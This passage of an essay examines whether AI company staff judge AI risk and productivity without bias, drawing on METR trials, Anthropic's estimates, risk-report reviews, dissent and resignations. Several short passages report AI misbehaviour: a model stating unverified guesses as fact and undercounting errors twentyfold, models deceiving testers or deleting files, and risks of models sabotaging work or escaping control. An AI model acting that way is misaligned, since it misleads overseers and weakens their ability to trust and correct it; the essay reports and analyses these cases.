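Experts can also misjudge their own work when they have nothing to gain by it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, the outside evaluator. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI could be used on each task. Most programmers used the code editor Cursor with the Claude models of early 2025.

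The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

The slowdown was measured with tools that companies have long since replaced, so the error of judgement is more relevant here. The participants knew their own projects well and had just done the work, yet they misjudged the effect by 39 percentage points and got its direction wrong. Outside experts did no better. Economists, mostly academics and doctoral students, predicted a 39 percent saving, and machine learning experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, predicted 38 percent. If owning shares in AI companies had caused the mistake, the economists should have been more accurate.

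METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, but called its data only very weak evidence of their size.

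The trial had a selection problem. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. If AI halves the time a programmer needs for three of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 15 percent overall, but the trial will find no saving if the programmer withholds those three. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and could not easily say how long any one task had taken.

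After the trial ran into difficulty, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Three questions about the value of their work, which METR considers more meaningful, produced medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that would have taken a long time but don't matter much, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project.

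METR doubted the highest answers. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR e-mailed responded.

METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They may have known about the earlier trial and corrected for it, or corrected too much. They may also do different kinds of work, or be less able to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, the result is more encouraging than those of the lawsuit experiments, in which people who learned about bias mostly expected to find it in their opponents. People may find it harder to dismiss a measurement of their own profession's error than a general warning. But METR's staff also have an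 interest in low estimates, which agree with their employer's best-known result.

### Anthropic's estimates of its own productivity

Anthropic has asked its staff the same sort of question about successive models, and their answers have risen quickly.

| | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Engineers and researchers | 50 percent more productive |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 staff | Median of 100 percent more, with a range from 30 to 700 percent |
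| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130 research staff | About four times as much output |

In the 2025 survey, Anthropic reported that staff used Claude in 60 percent of their work. The fourfold figure is the median answer to an internal poll, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a similar average, compared with working without AI, and said that it took the result seriously.

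The models did improve over this period, so some of the rise must be real. The dispute is about how much, and it starts with what the question means. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. A critic who follows these figures closely thought this very unlikely and guessed that the real gain was about 1.55 times. People who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it has greatly sped up and forget the slower ones that will now take up most of their day. In a podcast interview that February, before Mythos Preview's release, Amodei had estimated the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20 percent.

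Others have tried to avoid self-reports by counting code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this might mean for research using a standard formula from economics. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and their output of code has grown by a factor *M*, their total output grows by

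*U* = *M*^β.

Researchers who spend half their time coding become about 2.8 times as productive when their code output increases eightfold, even if AI helps with nothing else. But Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

The most doubtful assumption is that the new code is worth as much as the old. In the 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If that held at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would amount to about 4.4 times, and researchers would be about twice as productive. Staff might also be writing a lot of code that hardly matters, partly because writing it has become fun. Kwa thinks these effects are probably too small to bring the productivity multiplier much below two, but others at METR disagree.

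As with other capabilities, a high figure helps Anthropic's sales, while a low one keeps the model below a danger threshold. The company's safety policy sets that threshold at the point where AI doubles its overall pace of progress. The Mythos Preview system card includes both a high figure, the fourfold gain, and a low one. It estimates that the overall pace had less than doubled, because research also depends on computing power.

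The two figures are compatible only if extra labour adds fairly little to progress. Kwa cites a rough formula in which progress grows with researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.55. By that formula, a true fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by a factor of 2.1, just over the threshold. Anthropic put the gain needed to reach the threshold at roughly ten times what it had observed, or around fortyfold, and has not published the full calculation. Its answer may be right, but the estimate leaves a lot of room for judgement, and the company benefits if the estimated speed-up is low.

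In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees made several claims that it had produced a major research contribution by itself. The company followed up these claims and found that each contribution was real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had looked only at positive claims, so it would not have noticed contributions that staff had underrated.

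None of this shows that shares or loyalty inflated the estimates. METR's respondents, most of whom had no connection with Anthropic, reported a threefold increase in speed. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase, but they were using a stronger model than the public could get, so a financial interest would explain little of the difference. The episode does show that people with great technical skill can badly misjudge something they experience every day. An interest in the answer could add to that error, and no one would be able to separate the two.

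### Judging without settled measures

An auditor can check a client's cash balance by writing to the bank, and its stock by counting it in the warehouse. For most items, accounting standards specify how the company should report the result, and a second auditor can repeat the work. Auditors rely on judgement where the rules are unclear, as in the cases Moore and colleagues chose for their experiment.

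For the gravest AI risks, almost every case is unclear. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works with METR, considers the companies' claims about this risk "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove.

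Some of the measures that did exist stopped being useful as the models improved. Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks, because a model that failed them could not be close to automating AI research. Mythos Preview beat the best human scores on all of them, so passing was no longer informative. By September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company had stopped running them for this purpose. Its main reason for saying that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to doing so. For Mythos Preview, one senior official had made that judgement after talking to employees and watching their work, and the company conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

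Insiders' knowledge is most useful here, but it is also hardest for outsiders to check. The staff may well be right, since nobody else has used these models so much on real research. But the reader sees only their verdict and cannot see σ² or *b*. Anthropic also redacted many of its measures of how much AI was speeding up its research, for confidentiality.

Experts can do better than this without waiting for an industry standard. One way is to give specific examples instead of a general impression. For Mythos 5, Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of the model by its own staff and found 41 in which it had stated an unverified guess as fact. Once, the model told an engineer that a software release was healthy after checking for only one type of error, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. A reader can judge whether a competent engineer would do that. The examples don't show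 what the model can do at its best, and the company chose which ones to publish, but they are far easier to challenge than a general impression.

Another way is to build a new test and state in advance what score would matter. Anthropic's CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The company says a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85 percent. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below an earlier model, Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artefact, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. That explanation is plausible, but an expert can nearly always find one like it. An agreed standard would specify beforehand when staff may set a score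 aside.

Anthropic has also asked a Claude model with access to internal discussions to review its account of a new model's safety. Drake Thomas, who works at the company, argued that outsiders can more easily trust a company not to lie about the result of such a review than trust its "subjective judgement of this messy question", according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, proposed also giving the reviewer deliberately unreasonable versions of the summary to see whether it objects. Without this control, outsiders couldn't rule out that the reviewer would approve any summary.

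Cotra would go further and have companies and outside investigators publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. Some of it will have to stay secret, but staff could also make their bias measurable by recording numerical forecasts on questions that will soon have answers, such as a model's score on a test it has not yet taken or the number of security incidents in the next three months. With the insider's standard deviation of 4 points, 16 such forecasts would be enough to estimate the average bias to within about 1 point, and an outsider could then correct for it with some confidence on similar questions. The correction might not hold for a forecast of catastrophe, where the employee has far more reason to want a particular answer and nobody can wait for the result.

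## Open disagreement inside the company

Auditors and doctors seldom criticise their own employers in public. Auditors have to keep their clients' affairs confidential, and a partner who thought the firm's methods were unsound would normally raise it with the other partners. Staff at frontier AI companies, by contrast, argue about safety on social media, sign open letters and sometimes resign with a public statement. In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon's warning and added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

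Nobody seems to have counted such criticism across the professions, but the difference looks large. It could mean that AI staff correct each other's biases through argument, making them less biased as a group than auditors, or only that some employees have noticed a bias that the company still acts on.

### What averaging removes

For one person who makes many estimates, the mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. Suppose that *n* people judge the same thing and the company uses their average. If they all share the bias *b*, and the rest of their errors are independent, then

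mean squared error of the average = *b*² + σ²/*n*.

Adding people shrinks the random error in their average estimate towards zero but leaves the bias unchanged. For example, an insider might underestimate a model's success rate by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, while an unbiased outsider's estimates have a standard deviation of 12.

| Number of judges | Error of the insiders' average | Error of the outsiders' average |
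|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 144 |
| 4 | 40 | 36 |
| 16 | 37 | 9 |
| 100 | 36.2 | 1.4 |

One insider is much better than one outsider, but four outsiders are better than any number of insiders. The table makes both groups look better than they are. Colleagues read the same test results and spend time together, so their errors are not really independent, and outsiders who all rely on the access a company gives them may share a bias of their own.

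Under the formula, disagreement within a group is poor evidence that the group is unbiased. If every employee's estimate fell by 6 points, the employees would disagree with each other as much as before. Outsiders can therefore learn something about σ from the range of opinion inside a company, but they can't learn anything about *b*.

Companies seldom average their employees' estimates. Employees argue, and a dissenter who points to evidence the others ignored can change their minds, which could also reduce the bias they share.

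### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that people who hear a persistent minority view tend to consider more options, even when that view is wrong. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. They tried several versions of the role, including one in which the advocate really held the view and one in which the others did not know what the advocate thought. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any version of the role. In a related experiment, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

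In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave members of small groups different facts about several job candidates, so that a group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members began with different favourites chose the best candidate more often, even when nobody had initially favoured that candidate.

Dissenters can therefore be useful without being right, because they make other people look again. An AI company would do better to have its risk reports reviewed by people who are worried than to ask a contented colleague to play the critic. But nobody's job or savings depended on the answer in these experiments, so dissent may have less effect in a meeting where everyone owns shares and the release is next week.

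### Formal review of a risk report

Anthropic has tried something close to this. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company judged the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger reviewed the report from inside the company, and METR reviewed it from outside. Hubinger's views on extinction are well known, and Ziegler, a former OpenAI employee, had signed a public letter about the dangers of AI in 2024. Both seem more like sincere dissenters than people appointed to disagree.

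Both reviews endorsed the rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The exchange led Anthropic to revise its account of how a model might cause harm, and to change its training so that a model's written reasoning would more faithfully reflect what it was doing. The reviewers changed much of the argument but not the conclusion. That could be because the rating was correct, or because authors and reviewers shared a bias. METR's agreement favours the first explanation, since its staff do not work for Anthropic.

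Audit firms have a similar procedure. US auditing rules require a second partner to review the main judgements in the audit of a listed company.

| | Second partner in an audit | Anthropic's internal reviewers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the firm issues its opinion | After the models were in use |
| Power | The firm cannot issue the opinion without the reviewer's approval | The authors published with some disagreements unresolved |
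| Distance from the work | Normally cannot have led the same audit in the previous two years | A separate team |
| Paid by | The audit firm, which the client pays | The company whose models they were reviewing |
| Who sees the review | The firm and its inspectors | Anyone, since Anthropic published it |

Anthropic does better only on publication. This was a pilot to practice for possible later obligations, so it would be unfair to expect the full powers of a second partner. But those powers matter, because a reviewer who can only comment depends on managers being willing to listen. Arthur Andersen's own experts objected to Enron's accounting and the firm's leaders overruled them. Engineers at manufacturers have been overruled too.

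Even a veto would not remove a bias that the whole company shares. The second partner shares in the audit firm's profits, which come partly from the client's fee, and so has a weaker version of the lead partner's conflict of interest. An Anthropic reviewer typically has the same kind of stake as the people who wrote the report.

### Open letters and exit agreements

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, because the companies knew far more about their systems than they had to disclose. Confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower laws helped little because they focus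 on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

Seven people signed by name. Six of them had already left their companies, and the other was Neel Nanda, a current employee of Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously.

They had recent reason to fear retaliation. Vox had reported the month before that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance there, refused to sign. He said his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OnLabor, a labour law blog, notes that he spoke out even though OpenAI had at first made his equity conditional on signing.

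OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. The company released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* also reports that OpenAI had reversed the policy.

These agreements make it harder to test whether people's estimates change after they leave. If departing employees stood to lose most of their savings by criticising OpenAI, their silence before mid-2024 is very weak evidence of what they believed. Many former employees still hold shares in the company they left.

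By July 2026, signing a letter had become much easier. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Dario Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen.

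A letter that the chief executive signs is hardly dissent. The signatories did not criticise any employer or ask any company to act alone, and they did not risk their jobs by agreeing with their boss. Thirteen signatures in 2024 may be better evidence of what staff sincerely believe than a thousand in 2026.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the later letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Employees cannot do this by worrying privately, because one who would support a slowdown if colleagues did too has to find out that they would, and that they know the same about everyone else.

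### The resignations of 2026

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc writes that he complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to race, and that private companies should not be making this decision by themselves, but did not accuse either company of faking the work. He left the industry. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, quotes him as saying that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Anthropic answered that its safeguards were among the industry's strongest.

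Coxon gave up equity, which makes it very unlikely that Coxon was advertising for Anthropic or hoping to profit. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign deserves the same credit. Neither sacrifice shows that the person had estimated the danger correctly, since people also give up money for false beliefs.

The warning reached the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of attention to AI risk in the following days, partly because chief executives also called for a slowdown. Nolan reports that Coxon addressed the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters in November, on the day the company listed its shares.

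David Robinson's departure from OpenAI bears more directly on safety judgements. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*), a job rather like that of a partner who signs audit opinions. In an October essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI's method was to release a model, look for problems and then improve the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*), and thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Robinson repeated the charge of a broken culture on the radio (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied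 that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

If the lead partner on 12 audits resigned and called the client's culture broken, investors would want to reread all 12 audit opinions. Robinson's published complaint is about haste and method, and he did not allege that any particular report was false. But readers of the safety reports he led could not have learned from them that he would come to think the company careless. A safety report gives the company's agreed position and usually leaves out its writers' doubts.

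Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, with no reported link to Robinson's resignation. Every company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether someone was dismissed for leaking or for criticizing the company.

### When the most worried people leave

Resignations can bias a company's view of risk even if they inform the public. In this invented example, a company has 100 employees, whose estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent. Each year the most worried tenth leave, and nobody else changes their mind. In the third column below, the company does not replace them, and in the fourth it replaces them with recruits whose views are spread as widely as those of the original staff.

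| Years passed | Highest estimate left among the original staff, without replacement | Average without replacement | Average with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 | 18 percent | 9 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 2 | 16.2 percent | 8.1 percent | 8.4 percent |
| 3 | 14.6 percent | 7.3 percent | 7.8 percent |
| 5 | 11.8 percent | 5.9 percent | 6.8 percent |

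If the true figure is 10 percent, the staff began with no bias on average and after five years underestimate the danger by several percentage points. If the true figure is 5 percent, the departures have brought the staff's average estimate closer to it. A yearly survey of the remaining employees would miss the change in the average, because each of them would give the same answer every time. Researchers would have to keep surveying people after they left.

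The number of strong objectors falls faster than the average estimate of the danger. If only people who put the danger above 15 percent would insist on stopping, the company that doesn't replace employees who leave starts with 25 such people and has 15 after one year, 6 after two and none after three.

Rapid hiring could slow this or speed it up. After three and a half years, Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI, which could reflect fast growth rather than quick departures. A company that doubles every year grows about elevenfold in that time, so at most 9 percent of its staff could have been there as long. Newcomers' views therefore matter far more than those of people who leave, and worried people may be less likely to apply.

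### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

A company can take a risk that all its employees would rather avoid. Its finances are no worse if it destroys the world than if it goes bankrupt, so commercial pressure alone gives it no reason to prefer bankruptcy. Employees do have a reason to prefer bankruptcy, but there are at least three ways their preference might not affect what the company does.

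The company may select for people who won't object. It might hire those who think the risk is small, who are shy about speaking up, or who would find it hard to quit. Recruiters may do this unintentionally by preferring candidates who seem to fit the culture.

Isolated dissenters also face a coordination problem. A company can replace one engineer who refuses to work on a release, with some delay and perhaps some loss of skill, but fifty engineers refusing together would stop the release. Each of the fifty has to decide without knowing what the others will do, and may reasonably conclude that refusing would mean losing their job and changing nothing.

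Finally, a company can keep information within separate teams, so one team may know about a danger while the people who could act on it do not. If that team has little funding or its members keep leaving, it will never persuade many colleagues. This is similar to the job-candidate experiment, in that a group could find the right answer only if its members pooled what they knew.

None of this requires a plot, since companies that happen to work this way may grow faster than others, and other companies may copy them. However, these mechanisms show only that a company with decent staff could behave badly, not how often that happens. They are also hard to refute, because a critic who finds no sign of selective hiring can always suggest that it happens more subtly.

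The OpenAI researcher who described the company's rapid growth gave a more mundane explanation for the lack of objections. For most colleagues, as for most people anywhere, a job is just a job, and they care about their pay, their families and whether the work is pleasant. Few of them want to try to settle deep disagreements, so it doesn't take a taboo to stop them. The researcher knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on a belief about extinction. The circumstances were complicated, and the researcher thought that others had done as much without losing their jobs.

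But the same employee agreed that selective hiring is "very real". Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who do join often become stressed and leave, usually because they feel sidelined or unhappy. Another participant replied that a company which drives worried people away is filtering them out, whatever it intends. Their departure has the same effect on the average opinion of those who remain, whether managers pushed them out or they left because they were miserable.

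### Should worried staff stay?

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, publicly asked safety-minded staff to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes gives way to making the next model easier to ship. He also described his own years of motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue research he loved. He was mainly a university professor during those years, which suggests that people can become attached to a line of work without owning shares in an AI company.

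Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. The departure example adds another. When a worried person leaves, the remaining staff are less worried on average and have lost someone who might have objected to a release. Campaigners outside the company can't fill that role, because they can't attend meetings about unpublished test results.

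This argument works only if the people who stay keep objecting. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon told Time magazine about an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which colleagues accept the race and focus on making their own work as safe as they can. A worried employee who has stopped arguing still raises the average level of concern in a survey but no longer affects decisions. Bengio also has an interest in the answer, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and told his readers that it lacks people like them.

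Some people who leave can still take part in safety judgements. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that the public will not support restraint while it cannot see what happens inside the companies, and says he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He writes that many former colleagues are terrified by the systems they are building and feel trapped, because someone less conscientious would replace them. In the terms of the formula, a move like Benton's takes a well-informed judge out of the group with the shared stake and gives outsiders some of the precision they lack, because the new recruit knows where to look. It also leaves Anthropic with one fewer internal critic.

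### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect only people who report a crime. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also protects these employees if they report breaches of SB 53 itself. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

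| What the 2024 signatories asked for | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticising the company over risk, and no threats to vested equity | A ban on contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports; public criticism is not covered |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body | An anonymous internal channel at large developers, with quarterly reports to officers and directors; no independent body |
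| Freedom to raise concerns with the public | No protection |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information when other routes fail | No protection |

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon trained models, so the law might not have covered him, and he posted his warning on social media. Robinson's job probably qualified, but a magazine essay is not a protected report. A general fear that superintelligence will arrive before anyone can control it might also not meet the requirement of a "specific and substantial" danger.

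Anthropic's stock market listing gave its employees some further protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud on shareholders. It would protect an employee who reported that Anthropic had misled investors about its safeguards, but not one who reported a terrible risk that the company had described accurately.

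When a listed company and its auditor part ways, US law requires the company to tell the public within four business days and describe any important disagreements over the previous two years. The auditor then writes a letter saying whether that description is right. A similar rule for the people who lead AI safety reports would make their disagreements with the company public even if they didn't want to publish an essay about them, and the company could give its side in the same filing.

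## Stakes that include the employee's own life

An auditor who wrongly approves a company's accounts may lose a licence, but the people who lose their savings are usually strangers. An AI company employee who wrongly calls a catastrophic model safe could die as a result, along with everyone they know. If interests bias judgement, the employee's interest in staying alive should push them towards the truth, and it looks far bigger than their interest in a salary or shares. Airline passengers reason similarly when they take comfort from the pilot being on the plane.

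Employees also have different incentives from their employer, which would lose no more money if the world ended than if it went bankrupt. Suppose a company can either release a model with a 1 percent chance of ending the world or hold it back and face a 2 percent chance of bankruptcy. If the company cares only about money, it should release the model, but nearly every employee should want to hold it back.

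### What one person's accuracy is worth

Unlike a pilot, who can turn the plane round after reading the weather correctly, an AI employee who reads a test result correctly can usually only tell someone. Seeing the danger protects the employee only if the company acts on the warning and its action prevents the disaster.

In an invented example, a new model has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. An employee who recognises the danger will object to the release, and one who has talked themselves out of it will not. The objection decides the matter with probability *k*. If the company does hold the model back, there is still an even chance that another company will release something just as deadly. Recognising the danger therefore lowers the employee's own risk of death by

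0.01 × *k* × 0.5.

The last column of the table values a life at $10 million, a little below the figures US regulators use when they weigh small risks.

| Employee | Chance that their view decides | Fall in their own risk of death | Worth to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on another team | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 | $50 |
| Safety evaluator | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4,000 | $2,500 |
| Head of safety | 1 in 4 | 1 in 800 | $12,500 |
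| Chief executive | Certain | 1 in 200 | $50,000 |

A 1 percent chance of dying gives the evaluator less reason to be accurate than it seems to, because accuracy removes only a fortieth of that risk. For the evaluator with $20 million in shares, objecting had an expected cost of $50,000. The reduction in risk would balance that cost only if the evaluator valued their own life at $200 million. Objecting also brings quarrels with colleagues and months of dread, whether or not anyone listens.

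*The Economics Of Illusion* (Akerlof, 1989) argues that voters have almost no individual effect on the result and so "almost no incentive for unbiased use of information". Most AI staff are closer to voters than to pilots, whose own decisions affect whether they survive. The chief executive is closer to a pilot, and is also so rich that losing a few hundred million dollars would change little in daily life. If fear of death sharpens anyone's judgement, it should sharpen the chief executive's.

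The public gains far more than the evaluator does. Across eight billion people, the same fall of 1 in 4,000 comes to two million lives. Nearly all of the evaluator's reason to be accurate therefore comes from caring about other people, and an auditor can care about them too.

People feel dread about a danger whether or not they can do anything about it, and they don't decide how carefully to read a test result by multiplying three probabilities. The dread might make them more careful, or it might make them look for a reason to stop feeling it.

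### Workers who come to believe their jobs are safe

George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled the second possibility in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions. In the model, higher wages draw workers into a hazardous industry, as FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) summarises it. Being afraid at work every day is unpleasant, so the workers persuade themselves that the job is safe. When protective equipment that is worth its price later comes on the market, workers who believe this see no point in buying it.

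The workers are not stupid. Econlib describes them as fully rational people who deliberately choose to be irrational, because the comfort is worth more to them than the protection. In simplified form, a worker will choose the false belief if

*F* > *qL* − *c*,

where *F* is what it costs the worker to live with the fear, *q* is the true chance of an accident, *L* is the loss from one, and *c* is the price of the equipment. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost $1 million, and the equipment costs $400, then protection is worth $600 more than its price. Workers who would pay more than $600 to be rid of the fear will believe the job is safe and go without.

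A helmet protects its wearer whatever other people do. The AI evaluator's equivalent is an objection that works one time in twenty, and then only if no other company releases a similar model. In the invented example, the objection was worth $2,500, before subtracting anything for the trouble of making it. Many people would pay more than that to avoid spending a year believing that their work might kill their children. The condition is therefore easier to meet at an AI company than in a factory with the same risk of death.

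There is some field evidence that people do this when their own health is at stake. *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (Orhun, Cohn and Raymond, 2024) reports a May 2020 survey of US workers who were at home because of Covid-19 and had no choice about going back. The sample was more than 3,800 people, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Workers due back soon thought they were less likely to catch the virus at work, and more likely to catch it at home, than workers due back later did. The gap was wider among people who were more likely to fall severely ill.

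The survival argument predicts that the people with the most to lose from a mistake would be the most careful, but their beliefs moved furthest in the comforting direction. The researchers relied on differences in return dates that the workers had not chosen, so it is hard to attribute the result to cheerful people volunteering to go back first. Unlike these workers, an AI employee can resign, but resigning does not protect anyone from a catastrophic model.

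Other research suggests that workers judge danger fairly well. Viscusi, in *Job Safety*, reports a study of 496 workers in which those in industries with higher injury rates were more likely to describe their jobs as dangerous. Viscusi also estimates that US workers receive about $245 billion a year, in 2004 dollars, in extra wages for risking injury. Workers who felt perfectly safe would have no reason to demand that extra pay. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984) describes people who take a job without fully understanding its risks, learn about them from experience, and quit if the experience is bad enough relative to the pay.

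Both findings can be true if workers tend to believe what is comforting but experience keeps correcting them. A factory worker sees colleagues get hurt. AI staff can learn from seeing models delete files or deceive a tester, but nobody can learn from having been wrong about extinction.

The model also fits poorly with what many AI staff say. Workers in the model stop believing in the danger, but Evan Hubinger warned publicly of extinction and kept working at Anthropic. If such people are comforting themselves, it must be with a narrower belief, such as that this particular model is fine or that their own work makes things better.

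### When other people's mistakes are the danger

In the factory model, each worker deceives himself on his own. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks when self-deception spreads through a group.

Several people share a project, such as a business strategy, and all receive the same good or bad news about it. Each can accept bad news or explain it away, and then decides whether to carry on. Those who accept it stop wasting their own effort but have to live with the dread of what is coming, while those who deny it keep their hope and carry on when they should have stopped.

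How a person responds to bad news depends on how others respond. Sometimes other people's excessive optimism helps everyone, as when a losing sports team keeps trying. The bad news is then less bad and easier to face. But if the project has become harmful, every colleague who carries on makes the outcome worse. Facing the truth then means accepting both the bad news and the damage that deluded colleagues will do, which makes it more tempting to look away. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. It can happen without anyone being bullied or copying better-informed colleagues, since everyone saw the same news.

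Let *p* be the chance of bad news, *G* the value of the project if the news is good, *D* the damage it does if people carry on after bad news, and *s* the share of each person's outcome that depends on the others. Bénabou's key condition is then

*p*(*G* + *D*) < *sD*.

When the condition holds and people care moderately about hope, the same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial, and neither will correct itself. Suppose bad news has a 10 percent chance, success is worth 1 and the damage is 4. The left side is then 0.5 and the right side is 4*s*, where *s* is the share of a person's fate that others control, so the condition holds once that share exceeds one eighth. The share is far higher for an AI company employee whose survival depends on thousands of colleagues and on rival companies.

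Raising the stakes does not reliably help. A bigger *D* makes the condition easier to meet. Bénabou finds that a worse outcome makes one's own mistakes more harmful, which favours realism, but also makes other people's denial more frightening. If people's fates are closely tied, the second effect can outweigh the first, and worse news can drive a realistic group into denial. Dickens's model in *Crime and Punishment Again* implies that heavier punishment can increase crime. People who face only mild penalties may have to persuade themselves that crime is not worth it, and that belief restrains them when an opportunity comes along. People who face severe penalties don't need to persuade themselves, so they may lack the belief when the opportunity comes.

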